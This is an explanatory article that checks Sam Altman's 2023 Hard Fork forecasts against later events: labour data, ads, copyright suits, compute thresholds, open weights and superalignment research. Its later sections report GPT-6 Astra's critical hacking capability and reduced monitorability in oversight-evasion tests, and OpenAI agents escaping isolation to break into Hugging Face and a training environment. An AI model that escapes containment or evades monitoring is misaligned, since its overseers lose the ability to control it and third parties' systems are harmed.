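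Altman admitted twice in 2026 that he had been too dramatic about subjects on which his Hard Fork forecasts had been calm. His dramatic and calm forecasts don't strictly contradict each other, because people can lose jobs in the short run and still find new ones later. But his evidence for changing his mind was thin. He had let AI answer his Slack messages and emails, and found that he valued dealing with people himself. OpenAI was also preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave him a reason to be reassuring.

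Payroll records look worse for young workers. In August 2025 the Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen published *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, a study of monthly data from the payroll company ADP on millions of American workers. They ranked occupations by exposure to AI, meaning how much of the work AI could do, then compared workers in more and less exposed occupations within the same firm so that a bad year for the whole firm would not distort the result. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 13 percent relative to the least exposed. Among software developers of that age, it was down nearly 20 percent from its peak in late 2022. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew.

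*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, also from 2025, found that chatbots had almost no effect on earnings or hours in Denmark. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces, in 11 occupations that included software development and customer support, and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. They compared people who used chatbots with people who did not, before and after ChatGPT appeared, and ruled out average effects of more than a percent or two. In October 2025 the Budget Lab at Yale reached a similar conclusion for the United States, using the government's monthly household survey. It found that the mix of occupations had not changed much faster since ChatGPT's release than it did when computers and the internet spread.

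These findings are more compatible than they seem. Workers in their early twenties are a small part of the labour force, so they can struggle to find work without noticeably changing a national average, and a study of people who already have jobs will miss those whom nobody hired. The cause of the American decline is more contentious. Technology companies had hired too many people during the pandemic, interest rates rose sharply in 2022, and firms cutting back often stop hiring beginners first. But young people's employment grew in occupations with little exposure to AI, which a general freeze on hiring beginners would not explain. AI is probably part of the cause, but it should not be blamed for the full 13 percent.

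Altman's doubt about learning to code therefore looks reasonable as a warning about entry-level jobs. The evidence is much more encouraging for experienced programmers, and becoming one requires learning to code. His expectation that people would stay busy has held for the workforce as a whole, though all three studies use data from before agents as capable as Astra went on sale.

### Advertising, creators and the Times

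Altman told Roose and Newton that ChatGPT carried no advertising by choice, but he did not say that it never would. In May 2024, at an event at Harvard, he called ads a "last resort". When Stratechery published *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman* in March 2025, it was an open question whether OpenAI should have an advertising product. The company announced in January 2026 that it would test ads. On 9 February, a little over two years after the Hard Fork interview, it began showing them to some American users of the free version and of Go, its cheapest subscription. It labelled the ads, placed them below ChatGPT's answers, and promised that advertisers would not influence those answers.

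OpenAI has done much less to share revenue with creators than Altman hoped. It opened a store for customised GPTs in January 2024 and said it would pay American builders according to how much people used their GPTs, but in March it started only a small trial. In October 2025 Altman said OpenAI would try to share revenue from Sora, its video app, with the owners of characters that users put in their videos. OpenAI has since shut down Sora, which The Next Web says used a lot of computing power and mattered less to the company than Codex, its coding tool.

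Large publishers did get money, mostly through licences. Axel Springer signed one in December 2023, and News Corp followed in May 2024 with a deal reportedly worth more than $250 million over five years. These licences pay an agreed sum to companies big enough to negotiate them, so small websites whose pages also helped to train the model get nothing from them.

Altman's view that the economics of the web would "probably" survive matters most to small websites, because they depend on visitors. The Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8 percent of their visits to Google pages that showed an AI summary, and in 15 percent of visits to pages without one. They clicked on a link inside the summary in 1 percent of visits to pages with a summary. Google tends to show summaries for questions that a few sentences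 can answer, so some of those people would not have clicked anyway, and Pew was studying Google's product rather than OpenAI's. Still, losing close to half of its search visitors would be hard for a site that depends on advertising.

The New York Times, which employed the hosts, had a direct interest in these answers. It had been negotiating with OpenAI for months before the interview, and on 27 December 2023, six weeks after the recording, it sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement. It alleged that they had trained models on millions of its articles, and that ChatGPT could reproduce some of them almost word for word. OpenAI replied that training on public material is fair use, the American doctrine that allows some copying without permission, and that the Times had manipulated ChatGPT to get the copies.

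In April 2025 Judge Sidney Stein let the main copyright claims go ahead. In January 2026 he upheld an order for OpenAI to hand over 20 million anonymised ChatGPT conversations, which the Times wanted to search for copies of its articles. He had not yet ruled on fair use. In a separate case in June 2025, William Alsup, a federal judge in San Francisco, found that Anthropic's training on books it had bought was fair use, but that building a library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic settled with the authors for $1.5 billion, far more than any creator has received through the kind of revenue sharing Altman hoped for.

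## What did he say about regulation, open source and safety, and what did OpenAI do?

Altman wanted governments to regulate AI before it caused serious harm. He told Roose and Newton that the rules should cover only frontier models, the most capable models at a given time, and should leave smaller companies and open-source projects alone. President Biden's executive order used a compute threshold, a legal trigger based on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Altman preferred a capability threshold, which depends on what a model can do in tests, whatever its size.

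He had held this position since the spring. In May 2023 he told a Senate subcommittee that a new federal agency should license the most capable models. Six days later he, Brockman and Sutskever published a statement on OpenAI's website that called for "strong public oversight" of the most powerful systems. They warned against "applying similar standards to technology far below this bar", as quoted in The Decoder. They also suggested that the leading laboratories could agree to limit how fast AI's capabilities grew each year, an idea Altman returned to in 2026.

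### Was he trying to shut out competitors?

The hosts asked Altman about a common accusation that leading AI companies were spreading fear of AI so that governments would pass rules that blocked their competitors. They attributed it to Andrew Ng, a Stanford computer scientist who co-founded the Google Brain research team, and to an executive they did not name. Altman replied that the rules he wanted would apply to companies like OpenAI and not to small ones.

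That answers part of the charge. A licence for frontier models would have burdened OpenAI but not a start-up with a small model. It would, however, have made things harder for the start-ups that want to build frontier models. A capability threshold also catches more developers over time, because any given level of capability keeps getting cheaper to reach. Unless regulators kept raising the threshold, a rule written for the strongest models of 2023 would by now cover models that hobbyists run at home. Altman wanted to regulate by capability and to leave open source alone, but those aims conflict once open models are good enough to be dangerous.

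### How much computing is 10^26 operations?

Biden's order applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. According to the text on GovInfo, a company developing or planning to develop such a model had to tell the government about the training, how it protected the model from theft, and how the model did in safety tests, but it did not have to ask permission.

Suppose a company has 100,000 chips, and each can do up to 10^15 operations a second. Together they can do 10^20 operations a second, so at full speed they reach the threshold in 10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 10^6 seconds, or about 12 days. In practice chips spend much of their time waiting for data. If they ran at 40 percent of their maximum, they would need about 29 days. The order also required companies to report any computing cluster with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations a second, which is the size of this one.

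Altman told the hosts that nobody was training at that scale yet, and he was probably right. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 operations to train, about a fifth of the threshold, and that Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, announced three weeks after the interview, took 5 × 10^25. These estimates are rough, and if Gemini actually took twice as many operations, Google was at the threshold.

The first model that Epoch AI puts above 10^26 is Grok-3, which Elon Musk's xAI released in February 2025. By the middle of that year, Epoch had added only Claude Opus 4, and called that estimate speculative. *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (Epoch AI, 2025) projected around 30 such models by the start of 2027, with 10 in its conservative scenario and 80 in its aggressive one. The number is uncertain because companies seldom disclose how much computing they use. GPT-6 Astra is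 very likely above the threshold, since OpenAI trained it on more than 100,000 chips, according to Axios.

Events have supported Altman's objection to compute thresholds. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, earlier GPT models had each been roughly a hundred times larger than the last, and GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 operations to continue the pattern. OpenAI used less and still got a better model. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists ways developers can reach frontier capabilities while staying under a compute threshold, such as building on an existing model or giving a model more computing power when it answers.

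Still, a regulator can know before training starts how much computing a company plans to use, but nobody can test a model until it exists. Lawmakers have mostly chosen computing thresholds. The European Union's AI Act sets one at 10^25 operations, and California's SB 53, a 2025 law, uses 10^26, according to *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026). AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, have adopted capability thresholds in their own safety policies, according to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026).

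### What OpenAI did when lawmakers wrote rules

California's 2024 bill SB 1047 came close to what Altman had described. It covered only models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10^26 operations to train. Developers would have had to write safety plans and be able to shut their models down, and the state could have sued them if a model caused a catastrophe.

OpenAI opposed California's AI safety bill, SB 1047. In August 2024 Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, wrote that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California, and that rules on frontier AI should come from the federal government. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the bill, replied that Kwon had not criticised a single provision. Two former OpenAI researchers, Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders, pointed out that Altman had repeatedly called for regulation but opposed it when it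 was actually proposed. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September, objecting that it singled out models by cost and size when smaller ones could be just as dangerous. Altman had made a similar point about compute thresholds.

Preferring federal rules was reasonable in August 2024, while Biden's order was in force. It became harder to defend after President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*). The order's reporting rule lasted less than 15 months and ended a month before Grok-3 came out.

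OpenAI did not ask for an equally strong replacement. In March 2025, it proposed that companies work voluntarily with the federal government in exchange for relief from state AI laws. In May, Altman told the Senate Commerce Committee that requiring government approval before companies released powerful models would be "disastrous." He wanted a single light-touch federal framework because he could not see how OpenAI would comply with 50 sets of state rules while competing with China.

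Critics called this a reversal, and on licensing they were right. In 2025 he said that requiring government approval for powerful models would be disastrous, but two years earlier he had asked for such models to be licensed, which is a form of government approval. He could fairly say that he had always wanted to exempt existing models, but that doesn't explain his change of position on powerful ones.

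OpenAI was less hostile to SB 53, Wiener's second attempt, which makes large developers publish their safety policies and report serious incidents. Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, asked Newsom in August 2025 to treat companies as compliant if they already followed the European code of practice or worked with federal testers. When Newsom signed the law in September, OpenAI welcomed it as a step toward harmony with federal rules. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at Encode, a small group that campaigned for the bill, accused OpenAI of intimidation after it subpoenaed his private messages about SB 53. Kwon answered that Encode had taken Musk's side in his lawsuit against OpenAI, and that the company wanted to know who was funding the group. That might explain questions about Encode's funding, but it is a poor reason to ask for Calvin's messages about the bill.

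In June 2026 Trump signed an order much like the federal side of the bargain OpenAI had proposed. Companies may choose to give the government access to a frontier model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, according to the text in the Federal Register. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) emphasises that the order authorises no compulsory licensing.

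### Did OpenAI become more open?

Altman made no forecast about open source. He defended other people's freedom to release their models but did not promise that OpenAI would do the same. At the time, OpenAI's most recent open-weight language model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run) was GPT-2, released in 2019.

His view of that record changed in January 2025, just after DeepSeek released its reasoning model for anyone to download. In a question-and-answer session on Reddit, Altman wrote that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" and needed a different strategy. He added that some of his colleagues disagreed and that changing the strategy was not the company's highest priority.

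OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, on 5 August 2025. The smaller one can run on a good laptop. A company cannot recall a model once people have downloaded it, and users can retrain it to remove its safeguards. Before the release, OpenAI therefore retrained the larger model itself to be as capable as possible at dangerous biology and hacking tasks. The model still fell short of the level the company classes as high risk.

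Two days later OpenAI released GPT-5, a stronger model, and kept its weights private. It has also kept Astra's weights private, according to Artificial Analysis. Meanwhile, Altman has increasingly warned about concentrated power. In *Our principles* (2026), he set out a choice between a future in which a few companies control superintelligence and one in which, as TechRadar quotes him, power is held "in a decentralized way by people". He repeated the worry to David Senra in August, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026). Selling access to a closed model lets many people use it, but OpenAI still decides what they can do with it and can cut them off. The best argument for keeping Astra closed is that it is so good at hacking.

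### GPT-6 and the agents that got out

Altman told the hosts that GPT-5 and GPT-6 would bring "very new things". GPT-5 was a weak example of a new danger. OpenAI applied its high-risk safeguards for biology to the reasoning version, but it had already applied them to an agent it released a month earlier.

GPT-6 Astra was the first model that OpenAI rated "critical" for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. According to Axios, the rating means that Astra may be able to find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human help. When OpenAI tested it with its safeguards off, Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.5 percent. Astra scored 42.4 percent on ExploitGym, a second test of the same skill, so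 it still fails at many attacks.

OpenAI slowed Astra's release to do more safety tests and gave only a small group of trusted testers access to its strongest hacking capabilities. It also admitted that Astra was harder to monitor than earlier models in tests of whether it could evade oversight. Reading a reasoning model's intermediate steps is one of the main ways to catch it planning something it shouldn't. OpenAI said Astra still seemed to struggle to hide the reasoning it needs for complex tasks, but called the decline in monitorability serious.

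Altman also said on Hard Fork that it would be a bad idea to set powerful agents free on the internet. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a test that was supposed to isolate them and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. This was a failure of containment rather than a broken promise, because OpenAI had not decided to release the agents. It suggests that Altman's warning was too narrow, since he was talking about deliberate releases.

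OpenAI paused training for two weeks and announced new security protocols. Altman called the break-in the company's biggest single wake-up call, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026). He said OpenAI should not train or release a model without a credible case that people could control it. In Axios' *Sam Altman's sobering siren*, he said he expected OpenAI to be "paced by how quickly we can make progress on alignment and safety". In September, the company paused training and testing of its most capable models after an agent escaped from a training environment. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the company as saying it did so "at a real competitive cost".

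### His call for limits

OpenAI's main argument for rules that bind everyone is that a careful lab would otherwise fall behind a careless one. In September, Altman asked the UN Security Council for shared standards on frontier AI. On 30 November, he and Brockman went further in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, proposing limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. These limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve. Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold.

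These are capability thresholds again, three years later, but now with a suggested measure, perplexity, which scores how well a model predicts text. A model that gives every correct next word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and a better model has a lower score. Perplexity takes little compute to measure and is hard to dispute, provided everyone tests on the same text. But it is incomplete, because training by reward can make a model much better at mathematics or hacking without making it better at predicting text. A model could therefore become far more dangerous while its perplexity stayed the same.

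Constantin points out that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that laboratories obeyed it, or what would happen to one that didn't. Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on learning technology, concluded that the proposal was a fancy way of saying there are no limits (*People must remain in control of the future*, 2026, a commentary that shares OpenAI's title). Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, thought it absurd for the head of a leading AI company to worry about speed as if someone else were responsible. He also noted that hours earlier Anthropic had made specific commitments to delay training its next model by at least six weeks and to wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve later ones.

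OpenAI's pauses show that it will sometimes slow down without a rule, so Landymore's criticism is a little unfair. Downes makes a better point, because the proposed limit has no number and no one to enforce it, so it does not yet limit anything. Whether Altman is being consistent also depends on who enforces it. If a government checks the safeguards, companies will need something close to the official approval that he called disastrous in 2025, but if the laboratories check themselves, the proposal adds little to their existing policies.

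On the podcast released on 6 December, Altman said governments would need to limit how intelligent AI becomes relative to people. He also wanted limits on how fast and how far AI may improve itself, because his confidence that full self-improvement would go well was "not super-high", Sanders reports. *Sam Altman says the singularity is near* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the same idea as an agreement among laboratories. Altman called the conclusion hard to accept for a "natural-born tech accelerationist". His position had changed greatly since his Senate testimony 19 months earlier, plausibly because of the Hugging Face break-in.

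### What happened to the superalignment team?

Superalignment is OpenAI's name for research on getting AI systems to behave as intended when they are more capable than humans. In July 2023 the company set up a superalignment team under Sutskever and Jan Leike. It gave the team four years to solve the main technical problems and promised it 20 percent of the computing power OpenAI had already secured.

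On Hard Fork, Altman said a first result was coming, and OpenAI published it a month later, on 14 December 2023. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, by Collin Burns, Pavel Izmailov and colleagues, examines how people could supervise AI systems much more capable than they are. People train today's models partly by judging their answers, but they will not be able to judge the work of such a system. The researchers could not test this directly, so they used a weak model in place of the human. A GPT-2-level model labelled examples, making many mistakes, and the researchers trained GPT-4 on those labels.

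They measured how much of the gap between the two models GPT-4 recovered. If the weak model scores 60 percent, GPT-4 trained on correct labels scores 90, and GPT-4 trained on the weak model's labels scores 80, it has recovered (80 − 60) ÷ (90 − 60), or two thirds. In the experiments, GPT-4 consistently did better than the weak model that labeled its training data. On language tasks it got close to the level of GPT-3.5 once the researchers trained it to favor its own confident answers over the weak labels. It recovered much less when it had to predict which chatbot answers people would prefer, a task closer to how companies train their products. Burns and colleagues also warned that a future model might imitate human mistakes more easily than GPT-4 imitated GPT-2's.

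Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and within days OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members to other research groups. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Altman replied that Leike was right and that OpenAI had "a lot more to do". Leike joined Anthropic that month to continue the same research. Fortune reported that OpenAI had never delivered the promised 20 percent and had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips. Even if kept in full, the promise would have covered a smaller share of OpenAI's computing power each year, because it applied only to what the company had secured by July 2023.
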